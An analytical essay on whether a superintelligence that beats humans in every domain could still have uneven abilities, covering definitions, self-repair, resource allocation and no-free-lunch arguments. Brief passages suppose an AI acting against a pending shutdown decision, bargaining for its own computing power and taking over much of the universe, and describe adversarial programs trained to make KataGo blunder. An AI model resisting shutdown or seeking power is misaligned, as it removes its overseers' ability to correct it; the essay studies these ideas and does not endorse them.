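# Whether an AI superhuman in every domain could still have uneven abilities

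## Two kinds of unevenness: below human level and above it

Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical AI that outperforms humans in all or nearly all intellectual domains. No such system exists, and perhaps none ever will. The definition allows a system to be better than every human at everything and still be far better at some things than at others. Similarly, an adult who beats a six-year-old at every game may win easily at chess but only narrowly at matching cards from memory. Researchers disagree about whether such unevenness would last and whether it would matter.

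Unevenness above human level differs from the unevenness of existing AI systems, which excel at some tasks and do worse than ordinary people at others. Three imaginary systems with invented scores show the difference. In each domain, the best human scores 100 and a competent professional scores 70.

| System | Chess | Proof-writing | Persuasion | Planning experiments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
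| A | 180 | 150 | 40 | 130 | 125 |
| B | 150 | 155 | 145 | 150 | 150 |
| C | 110 | 270 | 105 | 115 | 150 |

A domain is a class of tasks judged together, such as chess or persuasion. Each row gives a system's capability profile, which is its level of ability in each listed domain. The lowest score in the row is the system's capability floor. A's floor is 40, well below a competent professional, so A has a sub-human gap at persuasion. B and C have no such gap, but they differ in their superhuman margin, the amount by which the AI exceeds the best human in a domain. B's margins range from 45 to 55 points, and C's from 5 to 170.

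"Uneven" and "jagged" both mean having abilities at markedly different levels. A is uneven in the familiar way, because part of its profile lies below human level. C is also uneven, but its whole profile lies above human level. C's scores are more spread out than A's (165 points from lowest to highest, against 140), yet it does not do badly in any of the four domains.

Whether B counts as even depends on the scale. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) compares AI models with a human population and treats a model as smooth if its peaks and valleys match the human ones. The paper's numerical index is zero for a model that is equally far above humans at every task. On that scale B is close to smooth. But suppose that a perfect persuader would score 150 and a perfect writer of proofs 10,000. Then B is close to the maximum score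 in persuasion and far below it in proofs. A domain's headroom is the distance between the best human performance and the best possible performance, and a system with equal margins over humans can have used up very different shares of it in different domains.

### Where the word "jagged" came from

The vocabulary of jaggedness developed to describe gaps below human level. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) reported an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some working alone and some with GPT-4, then the most capable model available. On 18 tasks that suited the model, consultants with GPT-4 finished 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better results. On a business problem chosen to be beyond the model's abilities, 84% of the consultants working alone reached the right answer, against 71% of those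 with GPT-4 and 60% of those who had GPT-4 plus a short lesson in using it. The "frontier" was the boundary between tasks where the AI improved consultants' performance and tasks where it worsened it. It was "jagged" because tasks that looked equally hard to a consultant could fall on opposite sides of it.

O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, dates the companion term "jagged intelligence" to 25 July 2024. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, used it that day for models that could solve complex mathematical problems but got wrong which of 9.11 and 9.9 is bigger. Ethan Mollick replied with a link to the consulting study, which he co-wrote, and Karpathy conceded that the phrase might have come from it. Metz (2026), in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, quotes another remark Karpathy made in 2024, that by human standards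 some things work extremely well and others fail catastrophically. System C never fails by human standards.

Such gaps can close quickly. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, Morris and colleagues give the human average as 64%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41%, and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 75%. Closing every such gap would bring all of an AI's abilities above human level, but evidence about how gaps close does not by itself show how uneven those abilities would then be.

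### What definitions of superintelligence require

The best-known definitions all set a minimum. The earliest is from the statistician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The word "all" means that even the machine's weakest intellectual ability must far surpass any human's. A machine that surpassed every mathematician but lost arguments to a good barrister would not qualify.

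Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the term standard, defined a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds" human cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Chilson and Schwitzgebel's 2026 paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*). He distinguished three forms, according to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of one of the book's chapters. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and does best at work that splits into parallel parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all. The three forms would excel at different tasks, so they differ in what Bostrom calls direct reach, meaning what a system can do as it stands.

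Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, set a minimum level for every domain. *Superintelligent*, his article on the AI alignment website Arbital, defines a superintelligence as either "strongly superhuman" or at least "optimal" across all cognitive domains. Strongly superhuman means better than all humans by a significant margin, and optimal means that nobody could do better. Yudkowsky needed the second option because of games like tic-tac-toe (noughts and crosses), where a person with a little practice already plays perfectly and no intelligence can force a win. Anything that meets this definition therefore has unequal margins over humans, since its margin at tic-tac-toe is zero.

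*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), sets the most demanding minimum. It defines "artificial superintelligence" as a system that is superhuman across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest, and it measures "superhuman" against large, well-coordinated groups of experts instead of individuals. The system must at least reliably outperform tens of thousands of experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and do so perhaps ten times faster. The experts get only the technology of 2010, because the human standard would otherwise keep rising as better tools made people more capable. In the extreme case, humans could match any superintelligence by building one and asking it.

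The four definitions set different minimums. The first three require a clear lead over humans, while DeepMind's requires a lead over a group the size of an entire research field. Bostrom's and DeepMind's also include the word "virtually", which allows for a few domains where humans stay ahead. None of the four sets an upper limit on any ability or a maximum ratio between the largest and smallest margins. System C would probably fail all four, since a 5-point lead at persuasion is hardly "far" or "greatly" or "significant". But if each of its scores rose by 1,000 points, it would pass every definition for which a 1,000-point lead is enough, and its abilities would be just as uneven as before.

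Genewein and colleagues come closest to addressing the shape directly. They base their terms on the Legg–Hutter score, a theoretical measure of intelligence that averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks, giving simpler tasks more weight. An ideal algorithm's score rises smoothly with computing power, but they say that the profiles of actual systems may well be jagged relative to human-level intelligence, and that progress may be jagged too. The score cannot rule this out because it is an average, and B and C have the same average.

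The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that AI is likely to meet such definitions. They use Susan Schneider's distinction between superintelligence and "savant" systems, which surpass humans in some areas but remain far below them in others. They think savant systems are much more likely, because AI systems have a different architecture from ours and will probably continue to have weak spots where humans do better. If they are right, sub-human gaps will persist indefinitely and C is a thought experiment. That is a reason to doubt the premise, but it doesn't settle what would follow if the premise were true.

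### Yudkowsky's ladder of relative ability

"Superhuman" covers a wide range of ability, which a companion article, Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal*, divides into levels. The levels describe an AI's ability in one domain relative to the people who program or operate it.

| Level | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly infrahuman | The AI can do nothing that its operators cannot do | Chess programs in 1966, against a human master |
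| Infrahuman | Clearly weaker than its operators, but capable of surprising moves | Chess programs in 1986, against a human master |
| Par-human | Wins some contests and loses others | Chess on a home computer in 1991, against a strong amateur |
| High-human | Performs as well as exceptionally competent humans | Chess programs just before 1996 |
| Superhuman | Always wins | Chess programs in 2006 |
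| Efficient | Human advice adds nothing to its performance | Chess programs in about 2016 |
| Strongly superhuman | Performs orders of magnitude better, or wins in ways that leave experts shocked | Go programs in 2017, which showed the first signs |
| Optimal | Perfect play | Checkers programs since 2007 |

The Go entry is based on a remark by human masters. They had thought they were one or two stones short of perfect play, but raised that to three or four after playing DeepMind's program AlphaGo. Stones are the head start a weaker player receives.

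An AI can be superhuman in a domain without being efficient. It is efficient, relative to humans, when it is so good that human advice cannot improve its choices. Suppose an AI finds the best move in 95 positions out of 100 and the best human finds it in 80. The AI is superhuman. But if the human finds the best move in three of the five positions where the AI goes wrong, and can tell which three they are, the two together can find it in 98. The AI is therefore not efficient, because a much weaker player can still improve its choices.

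Chess went through a period like this. For some years after programs had begun to beat every human player, a human and a program playing as a team, known as "centaur" or "advanced" chess, could still do better than a program alone. Arbital dates this period from 2006 to roughly 2016. The end date is uncertain because the article includes a request for a citation and relies partly on the observation that little had been heard of centaur chess lately. Efficiency matters in arguments about safety because it justifies assuming that an AI will not overlook an option that a human can see. Superhuman performance alone does not justify that assumption.

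Genewein and colleagues considered using a similar idea in their definition. Under this version, which they call "human obsolescence", a system is superintelligent once it scores virtually the same alone as it does together with a large group of humans. They note that this sets a higher bar than their own definition, potentially quite a bit higher. They decided against it, partly because readers might wrongly infer that people would have no role left.

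Optimal play is a further step beyond superhuman play, and small games make it possible to check. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) reports tests of programs that learn by playing against themselves, as DeepMind's AlphaZero does, on Connect Four and on Chomp, a game in which players take turns biting pieces off a grid. For both games, an exact calculation can establish who would win from a given position if both sides played perfectly. In some positions that were lost for the player to move by that calculation, the player still won because its opponent, a copy of the same program, failed to exploit the advantage. The paper's central conclusion is that superhuman play is not the same as perfect play.

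According to Arbital, the levels also don't always come in the same order. Humans can play tic-tac-toe optimally, so an AI that does the same is not superhuman. In a more complex game, an AI might astonish masters with its play and still have strange weak spots where a master can see that its move is wrong. That AI would be "strongly superhuman" but not "efficient".

### How finely to cut the domains

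That last possibility raises a problem with the phrase "every domain". Chess is one game, while mathematics covers thousands of different activities, and domains have no natural boundaries. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that there are so many possible goals and environments that any scheme for sorting and weighting them would be arbitrary. The schemes in use vary widely in how finely they divide abilities. Morris and colleagues mention theories of human cognition with ten to twenty broad abilities, a US government list of 232 work activities, and a European list of about 14,000 skills. They warn that too few categories can hide important spikes and dips, while too many make the profile unwieldy.

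If a system's score in a broad domain is the average of its scores on the parts, dividing the domain more finely lowers its weakest score or leaves it unchanged, because the weakest part can never score above the average and usually scores below it. For example, on a scale where the best human scores 100, a system might score 200 in 999 kinds of position and 20 in the remaining one. Its average is 199.8, nearly twice the best human's score, but if each kind of position counts as a separate domain, the system is below human level in one of them. The human standard also rises, because a narrower domain is more likely to have a specialist who is better at it than the best all-round player, and this narrows the AI's margin further.

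The Go program KataGo is a real example of a superhuman system with a narrow weakness. It was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opposing programs to look for its weaknesses. Their attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at settings where KataGo is stronger than any human. Amateurs could beat the attacker, but it won by steering the game into situations where KataGo blundered badly. Human experts who learned the strategy could then consistently beat KataGo and other superhuman programs without a computer's help. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reported that three ways of defending KataGo all failed. New attackers, which took relatively little compute to train, still made the defended programs blunder in ways that humans would not. How much a narrow weakness matters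 therefore depends on who chooses the tasks. KataGo's average is so high because these situations hardly ever come up in ordinary play, but an opponent who knows about them can create them in almost every game.

Arbital's article on superintelligence calls a machine "weakly superhuman" if it is better than all humans most of the time and better than most humans all of the time. That grade seems to fit KataGo, although even the second condition fails once ordinary players learn the trick. It is more useful to say that whether KataGo is superhuman at Go depends on whether "Go" names one domain or many.

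From here on, a domain is a skill or field that people recognise and practise as one thing, such as Go, proof-writing or persuasion. An AI's level in a domain is its average over the tasks that ordinarily arise there. An AI is superhuman in every domain if its average exceeds the best human's in each one, except that it need only equal the best human where no improvement is possible, as in tic-tac-toe. By this definition, KataGo is superhuman at Go. A system that was superhuman in every domain might likewise have weaknesses within many of them that a person could still exploit.

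The strictest reading would count each choice as a separate domain. An AI that no human could better in any of them would be efficient everywhere. Yudkowsky's use of "superintelligent" comes close to requiring this, since the Arbital article says the term should almost always imply estimates that no human or group of humans could improve on. That is a considerably stronger assumption than being superhuman in every domain, and anyone who relies on it has to defend it separately. It would remove the pockets of weakness, but the AI's margins over humans could still be unequal. It could be a little better than us at persuasion and vastly better at proofs.

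## The view that a superintelligence would even out its own abilities

On this view, a superintelligence's abilities would be uneven only temporarily, because a system that is superhuman in every domain is also better than any human at AI research and could use that skill to improve itself. System C from the first table writes proofs far better than the best human (270 against 100) but is barely ahead at persuasion (105). If C can work out why its persuasion lags behind its proof writing, it may be able to fix the problem.

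### Direct and indirect reach

The argument owes most to Bostrom's 2014 book, which describes speed, collective and quality forms of superintelligence that differ in direct reach. The speed form is best at tasks with many steps that must be done in order, and at 10,000 times human speed it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. The quality form could solve problems that neither faster thinking nor more thinkers would solve. Bostrom compares this to literature, where an office building full of hack writers may not be able to produce what one genius can.

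A system's indirect reach, by contrast, is what it could do after building whatever it lacks. *Superintelligence 5* reports Bostrom's view that the three forms of superintelligence have equal indirect reach. Given time, a speed superintelligence could do the research needed to design a quality superintelligence, and a quality superintelligence could design faster hardware or organise a collective. Each form could therefore eventually solve any problem that another can.

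Bostrom makes a similar argument about particular skills. *Superintelligence 8*, another summary by the same reading group, lists six "superpowers": improving intelligence, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. An AI has one of these superpowers only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of the world. Bostrom accepts that AI systems might have very different skill profiles, but he thinks that some skills can produce others, and improving intelligence is the clearest case. An AI with strong research skills and poor social skills could use its research skills to build social ones, even though the two have little in common. Strategic planning could produce other skills less directly, for example if the AI arranged for human programmers to concentrate on improving it.

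### How self-repair would work

Applied to C's persuasion, the repair would take five steps.

| Step | What C would do | What the step requires |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Find that it persuades people less often than it could | Feedback on failures, and some idea of what better performance would look like |
| Measure | Devise a score for persuasion | A score that goes up only when the ability does |
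| Build | Train itself further, write a tool, or make a copy that specialises in persuasion | Data, computing power and a method that works |
| Test | Try the new version on unfamiliar people and subjects | Cases that played no part in the training |
| Absorb | Make the improvement part of its normal operation | A way to use the new skill when it is relevant, without damage to other skills |

A system needs more than feedback to notice and correct its weaknesses. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) emphasises metacognition, the monitoring and correcting of one's own performance, which lets people make up for their weaknesses. Its example is a student who puts off work, gets a D in a midterm exam and then tries harder. The paper contrasts this with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which kept to a bad strategy when working on a chess endgame, even though it had both feedback and tools.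 Later models may well do better, as the paper allows, but they would still need metacognition, because a system that sees its failures and carries on as before will not repair them.

A failure can also have several causes. *The Trinity* (2026), which describes AI agents that improve themselves by looking for gaps in their capabilities, sorts observable patterns of failure under six capabilities. Most of the benchmarks it uses require more than one of the six, so a low score alone doesn't show which one to improve. Likewise, C might lose an argument because it misjudged the listener or because it had the facts wrong.

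*Learning to Live* (2026) describes a small working example of building and absorbing. Its system, ReSight, answers questions about stored observations of a physical environment. One agent handles routine questions with existing tools, and a separate coding agent writes new programs for the difficult ones. A search tool might find pictures of an object without giving its position, and written descriptions might mention that someone picked it up without reliably showing how many times. Thinking for longer with the same tools would not necessarily help, so the coding agent writes programs that locate and count. Absorbing a repair means keeping a method for finding facts, which the paper distinguishes from storing a fact because a method changes what the system can do, while a stored fact mainly changes its memory.

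*BioAgent* (2026) describes the testing step for a system that carries out laboratory protocols. The system first checks whether its existing skills are enough for a task, and it learns only what is missing. A new skill has to succeed in at least 60% of learning trials before the system tries to validate it as part of a whole task. If the chosen tool has a poor record, the system reconsiders its approach and, where necessary, asks for more teaching, so the loop sometimes depends on outside help.

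These are repairs to small, well-defined gaps, and persuasion is a broad, poorly defined skill. But a superintelligence would have advantages that no human learner has. According to *Superintelligence 5*, people or AIs could edit digital minds easily and without destroying them, copy them at will and perhaps merge their memories. Digital minds could also have dedicated software for tasks where humans rely on slow general reasoning. C could make a thousand slightly different copies of itself, test them all and keep the most persuasive. AI improving AI may not be far off. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) forecasts that AI will come to do AI research from end to end.

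Morris and colleagues think jaggedness will probably last, but they present self-repair as the alternative. They grant that jaggedness could be an artifact of one stage of AI development, and that a sufficiently advanced system would "by definition" be able to direct its own learning and so remove any relative skill deficits. The phrase "by definition" makes this sound more certain than it is. A definition can require that a superintelligence be able to repair any weak ability, but whether it would repair all of them, and how far, depends on its circumstances and goals. They also define smoothness as an equal lead over humans at every task, and it is hard to see why a system that improved itself for its own purposes would aim for that.

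### Abilities at the time of a decision

Indirect reach doesn't account for how long it takes to build the other forms of superintelligence. Bostrom argues that present-day humans have the same indirect reach as the three forms, assuming we can eventually build one. But we are clearly not their equals now. They differ from us in that any of them could build the other forms much sooner than we could.

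Suppose C needs three weeks to make its persuasion as strong as its proof-writing. In a negotiation tomorrow, it would still have only a narrow lead over the best human negotiator. If that negotiation determines how much computing power C gets, the temporary weakness could have lasting effects.

A defender can answer that a sensible system would wait. Bostrom describes a "wise-singleton sustainability threshold", a level of ability above which a patient system that takes care to avoid catastrophe could eventually take over much of the accessible universe. The threshold seems to be low. *Superintelligence 8* notes that human intelligence is enough to pass it, and that some skill sets strong in only a few narrow areas would be too. Such a system can start with uneven abilities and acquire the rest without hurrying.

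But the threshold applies only to a system with no opponents. If a rival is improving at the same time, or if people are about to decide whether to shut the system down, waiting has drawbacks and may be impossible. The reach argument is therefore strongest for a system that sets its own timetable. For any other system, it matters in what order it gains its abilities and how much time passes between them.

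### Equal returns, unequal abilities

Even a system with plenty of time has to decide what to improve. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) describes a roughly rational agent as one that invests where it expects the highest returns. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) states the consequence for a system that can redesign itself, which he calls the "resource balance principle". The system should divide its resources so that a small increase in any subsystem's share would contribute equally to its goals. If the increase would contribute more in one subsystem than in another, the system gains by moving resources there.

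This principle equalises marginal returns, meaning the benefit from the next unit of resources. It doesn't equalise levels of ability. A simple illustration, with invented numbers, shows the difference. Suppose that a system has 100 units of resources to spend on two abilities, research (*x*) and persuasion (*y*), and that each unit of ability costs one unit of resources. Research matters four times as much to its goals, and each further unit of either ability is worth less than the one before. The system then maximises

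4 ln *x* + 1 ln *y*, where *x* + *y* = 100

and ln is the natural logarithm. The next unit of research is worth about 4/*x*, and the next unit of persuasion about 1/*y*. With an even split of 50 and 50, these come to 0.08 and 0.02, so the system should move resources from persuasion to research. It should stop when 4/*x* = 1/*y*, which means that *x* is four times *y*. The solution is *x* = 80 and *y* = 20, where the next unit is worth 0.05 in either place. The total value is then about 20.5, against 19.6 for the even split.

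The system is now doing as well as its budget allows, and it is four times as good at research as at persuasion. It has noticed the difference and could remove it, but would be worse off if it did. This result holds even though persuasion is essential. Because ln *y* falls without limit as *y* approaches zero, a system with no persuasion ability would do infinitely badly.

Two abilities end up equal if success depends entirely on the lower one. Any resources that raise one above the other are then wasted, so the best split is 50 and 50. Some projects are roughly like this, since a plan can fail at its weakest step, and I think they provide the best argument for expecting a self-improver to even out its abilities.

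 Even so, the levels would be equal in whatever units the project calls for, and the system's leads over humans could still differ widely.

A system's goals therefore affect which abilities it develops. Omohundro imagines a chess robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. It would want more computing power, and money for chess books and tutors. By the resource balance principle, it would keep learning to persuade people only as long as that brought more wins than spending the same effort on chess.

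*Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026), a theoretical paper on how training effort spreads across abilities, gives some support to each side. It suggests that some lasting gaps exist because training systematically neglected abilities that were within reach, and a self-improver could close those gaps. But the paper also predicts that greater scale will not necessarily remove jaggedness if the training objective keeps favouring some abilities over others. The system would have to redirect its effort as well as increase it, and in the budget example it has a good reason not to redirect it.

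### Weaknesses without a good measure

So far we have assumed that C knows how persuasive it is. In practice, measuring this may be the hardest step, because a system that trains against a score can raise the score without improving the ability. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target. For example, C might train on ratings from test audiences and become very good at making arguments that sound convincing for ten minutes but no longer persuade the audience the next day.

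In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) disputes what he calls almost the default story of AI progress, in which superintelligence across all domains arrives shortly after AI research is automated. He argues that automating research is not enough, because models also need deployment and data from the real world, much as a body needs pain and a company needs profit. Without such a signal, a self-improver cannot tell which of its changes are improvements.

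Some signals are also slow. It may take decades to learn whether advice about a child's education or a country's constitution was good, and thinking faster doesn't shorten the wait. To a speed superintelligence that thinks 10,000 times as fast as a human, a one-year trial would feel as if it lasted 10,000 years. The system could use the time to build simulations of people and institutions, but it would still need real results to check them.

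Knowing about a weakness also doesn't guarantee a sound repair. The people who tried to defend the Go program KataGo knew which kind of attack they wanted to stop, and every game had a clear result, but new attackers still beat all three of their defences. A superintelligence would presumably do better, but the hardest weakness for it to fix would be one in the repair process itself. If C is poor at judging whether an argument is persuasive, it may for that reason wrongly conclude that its persuasion needs no work.

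### If resources grow fast enough

A defender of self-repair can concede much of this and reply that the budget won't stay at 100. If it grows to 10,000, the same formula gives 8,000 units of research and 2,000 of persuasion. The ratio is still four to one, and the gap has grown from 60 units to 6,000. But if no important task requires more than 1,000 units of either ability, the system has more than enough of both.

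The profile might even become more level. Suppose ability grows only with the logarithm of resources and the system's goals depend on ability directly, with research again counting four times as much as persuasion. The formula and the best split stay the same, but the abilities are now ln *x* and ln *y*. On a budget of 100, research is about 4.4 and persuasion about 3.0. On a budget of 10,000, they are about 9.0 and 7.6. The gap stays at about 1.4, but research's percentage lead shrinks from 46% to 18%. Whether growth evens out the profile depends on how resources turn into ability and on whether one compares abilities by their difference or their ratio.

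How fast the budget would grow is a separate dispute. Yudkowsky compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, in which everything depends on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. He sets out three possibilities for an AI that reinvests its gains in further improvement:

- With *k* below 1, the process fizzles. If the return on an amount of work *w* is only its logarithm, then 100 units of work yield about 4.61, and reinvesting that gain raises the yield to only about 4.65. Further rounds add almost nothing.
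- With *k* slightly above 1, growth is steady and exponential, much like the growth of the world economy, though it may speed up as AI does more of the work.
- With *k* far above 1, there is an intelligence explosion. The argument for this case is that human evolution did not need exponentially more selection to produce large gains in thinking, and that an AI could reinvest its gains in a bigger and faster mind, which humans have never been able to do.

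The defender's reply works only if the third possibility holds, or if the second holds and the system has a long time to improve. Under the first, the budget hardly grows, so the system can't make up for the abilities it chose to neglect.

Bostrom argues that an AI's abilities would grow rapidly. He models the rate of improvement as the effort that goes into improving a system divided by the difficulty of improving it, which he calls "recalcitrance". As *Superintelligence 6* reconstructs the argument, effort climbs ever faster once the AI does most of the work on itself, while the difficulty doesn't rise much. The summary finds this unpersuasive. Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that such growth assumptions lack adequate support, and that neither Bostrom nor the philosopher David Chalmers has overcome the case for scepticism. Yudkowsky favours the intelligence explosion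 hypothesis but treats the size of the returns on self-improvement as an open problem, which seems the fairest description.

Rapid growth would also have to raise every ability past a fixed level. Bridge design may have such a level, and in some domains the stronger ability may reach the limit of possible performance first. In hacking or negotiation against another AI, the level depends on the opponent, which may be improving just as fast. Growth also helps least with the abilities that C cannot measure. A hundred times the computing power would let C produce a hundred times as many candidate repairs, but it would still have to wait to find out which ones worked.

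## The view that unevenness is permanent at every level of intelligence

Some researchers expect unevenness to last no matter how fast a system's resources grow, because they trace it to the nature of intelligence or learning. Their arguments establish several kinds of unevenness, but fewer of them establish the kind found in system C. Its leads over the best humans range from 5 points in persuasion to 170 in proof-writing, all in domains that people care about.

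### Many dimensions and no common scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. There are very many types of goals and environments, and a system can be good at one combination and poor at another, so intelligence has very many dimensions. Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider any single scale arbitrary because it would have to weigh all of these dimensions against each other. A system might score 3.56 on one model of general intelligence and get a very different score on another that is about as plausible.

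Proponents draw much of their evidence from humans and other animals. They cite the psychologist Howard Gardner, who argued that humans are predisposed to several specific intellectual operations and have no all-purpose mechanism. For instance, picking out objects in a cluttered room takes sophisticated processing but has no obvious connection with solving verbal puzzles. Animal species likewise tend to be good at what their way of life demands and poor at much else. This part of the argument is weaker to the extent that abilities are correlated, as human scores on many tests are.

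Even if proponents of this view are right that abilities in different domains share no common scale, it doesn't follow that humans must keep a lead somewhere. An AI can be compared with humans within each domain, which requires no common scale. If it beats them in every domain, it comes out ahead however the domains are weighted, just as a decathlete who beats a rival in all ten events does however the events are weighted.

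Claims of unevenness are hard to support without a common scale. Calling C uneven because it leads by 170 points in one domain and 5 in another assumes that a point means the same in both. If every way of matching up the points is arbitrary, so is the conclusion that C is uneven. One can still choose a scale for a particular purpose. For example, if the measure is how often C beats the best human, C might win every time in all four domains and count as perfectly even.

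Chilson and Schwitzgebel also doubt that AI will surpass humans in virtually every domain, which is a separate and stronger claim. They build on Schneider, who uses the term "hyperintelligence" for both superintelligences and uneven savant systems. By their account, Schneider counts chatbots such as ChatGPT and Llama 2 among the savants. Developers would have to dumb down some of these chatbots' skills to make them pass for normal humans, yet the chatbots struggled with tasks as basic as counting. Schneider warns that anyone who expects AI to become humanlike before it becomes superhuman may miss the change. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect this mixture of strengths and weaknesses to last because AI's architecture differs from ours.

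A different architecture makes it likely that different things will be hard, but it doesn't follow that people will stay ahead at some of them. A pocket calculator works nothing like a brain, and it beats us at all the arithmetic it can do. Whether humans keep a lead depends on how much it costs to give an AI the abilities that come most easily to people, and on how much anyone is willing to spend. Chilson and Schwitzgebel mention that AI systems struggle to read everyday visual scenes reliably, but visual gaps have closed before, as on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Their forecast is reasonable for AI as engineers now build it, but the many-dimensions argument doesn't show that it must come true.

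### The no-free-lunch theorem

A mathematical result seems at first to rule out superiority at everything. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, considered algorithms that search for the best of a finite number of options. The algorithm tries one option at a time, sees its value and uses what it has seen so far to choose the next. Their theorem is that any two such algorithms perform equally well on average over all possible problems. In symbols, for algorithms *a*₁ and *a*₂,

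Σ *P*(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₁) = Σ *P*(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₂)

where *d* is the list of values that the algorithm finds in *m* tries on problem *f*, and the sums run over every possible *f*. An algorithm that climbs towards a peak therefore does no better on average than one that heads downhill, and neither beats choosing at random.

A small example shows why. Each of three boxes in a row either holds a coin or is empty, so there are eight possible arrangements. An AI and a human may each open one box. The AI always opens the left box, and the human always opens the right.

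| Where the coins are | AI finds a coin | Human finds a coin |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | No | No |
| Left | Yes | No |
| Middle | No | No |
| Right | No | Yes |
| Left and middle | Yes | No |
| Middle and right | No | Yes |
| Left and right | Yes | Yes |
| All three | Yes | Yes |
| Total | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

The totals are equal, as the theorem implies. But suppose only two of these arrangements occur in practice, "left" and "left and middle". Then the AI beats the human at every problem anyone faces. The human makes up the difference on "right" and "middle and right", which never occur.

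The theorem applies to humans as much as to machines. Averaged over all possible problems, a grandmaster's way of searching is no better than a random one. People do well because the problems they meet have patterns that suit their methods, and an AI can do better still if its methods suit those same problems more closely. Wolpert and Macready make this point when they explain why their result is consistent with algorithms that work well in practice. The AI must then do worse than people, on average, on the remaining problems, but nobody would notice this weakness because most of those problems have no pattern at all.

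*A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions* (Igel and Toussaint, 2004) gives the exact condition for the theorem to apply to a smaller set of problems, such as the ones people care about. All algorithms have the same average performance over a set of problems if and only if the set is closed under permutation, which means that shuffling the values among the options always produces another problem in the set. The problems people care about don't meet this condition. For example, finding the highest point on a map is a familiar problem, but if someone cuts the map into squares and shuffles them, it no longer shows a landscape and walking uphill stops helping.

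The theorem also counts only the number of different options tried, and Wolpert and Macready exclude the time that a search takes. It therefore doesn't account for the advantage of a system that tries ten thousand times as many options in an hour. For all these reasons, the theorem leaves open whether an AI could beat humans at every task they care about and how even its leads would be.

### Specialists and generalists

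Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who until recently led AI research at Meta, draws a stronger conclusion from the theorem. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), which he co-wrote, argues that there is no such thing as a general intelligence, human or artificial. Evolution made people good at what survival required, such as seeing, moving and planning. Magnus Carlsen, often considered the best chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards, since it isn't difficult to write a program that plays far better.

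Besides the no-free-lunch theorem, they offer an argument from finite resources. If a system spreads a fixed amount of energy over an endless number of tasks, the share for each approaches zero, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will outperform it. This is sound for endless tasks, but people care about a finite number. Suppose a developer has 1,000 units of effort and 50 domains to cover, and 15 units are enough to pass the best human in any of them. An even split gives each domain 20 units, and the resulting generalist beats humans at everything. A specialist that puts all 1,000 units into protein folding will far outperform the generalist there. The argument shows that a generalist won't be the best possible AI in each domain, but not that it will be worse than humans in any of them.

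They also cite negative transfer, which occurs when tasks compete for the same parts of a model and training on one makes it worse at another. They acknowledge that tasks with a common structure can help each other instead. Some models also reduce the conflict by sending each input to a specialised subset of their parameters. They say an AI that folded both proteins and laundry would probably not match a protein specialist unless it recovered that kind of specialisation internally. This exception is large, because Genewein and colleagues allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of instances working in parallel, some of which could be specialists.

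The evidence so far is mixed. AlphaFold, the specialised system that transformed protein structure prediction, is the best evidence for Goldfeder and colleagues' view. But Genewein and colleagues list things today's frontier AI can do at high cost, including proving the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computing and translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. General-purpose models have turned out to be good at more unrelated tasks than a strict preference for specialised systems would suggest.

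Goldfeder and colleagues leave more room for broad superiority than their title suggests. Their "superhuman adaptable intelligence" can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They measure it by how quickly it learns new skills and don't require it to have mastered every human task at once. Such a system would be uneven at any given moment, but it could soon overtake humans at any task where they still led. In Bostrom's terms, its indirect reach covers everything people do, though its direct reach is limited.

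Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already answered LeCun publicly in December 2025, accusing him of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. By his definition, a general system has an architecture that could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Hassabis counted brains and AI foundation models as approximate examples, and thought it mattered more that humans invented chess than that they play it imperfectly. Goldfeder and colleagues replied that real limits on memory, time and attention mean people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

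Hassabis and LeCun's group disagree less than their tone implies. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree around the problems it learns from, and LeCun's group did not deny that people can learn a remarkable range of things. Unevenness matters for what a real system will be good at next year, and we can't infer that from Hassabis's claim about what a general system could learn with unlimited time and memory.

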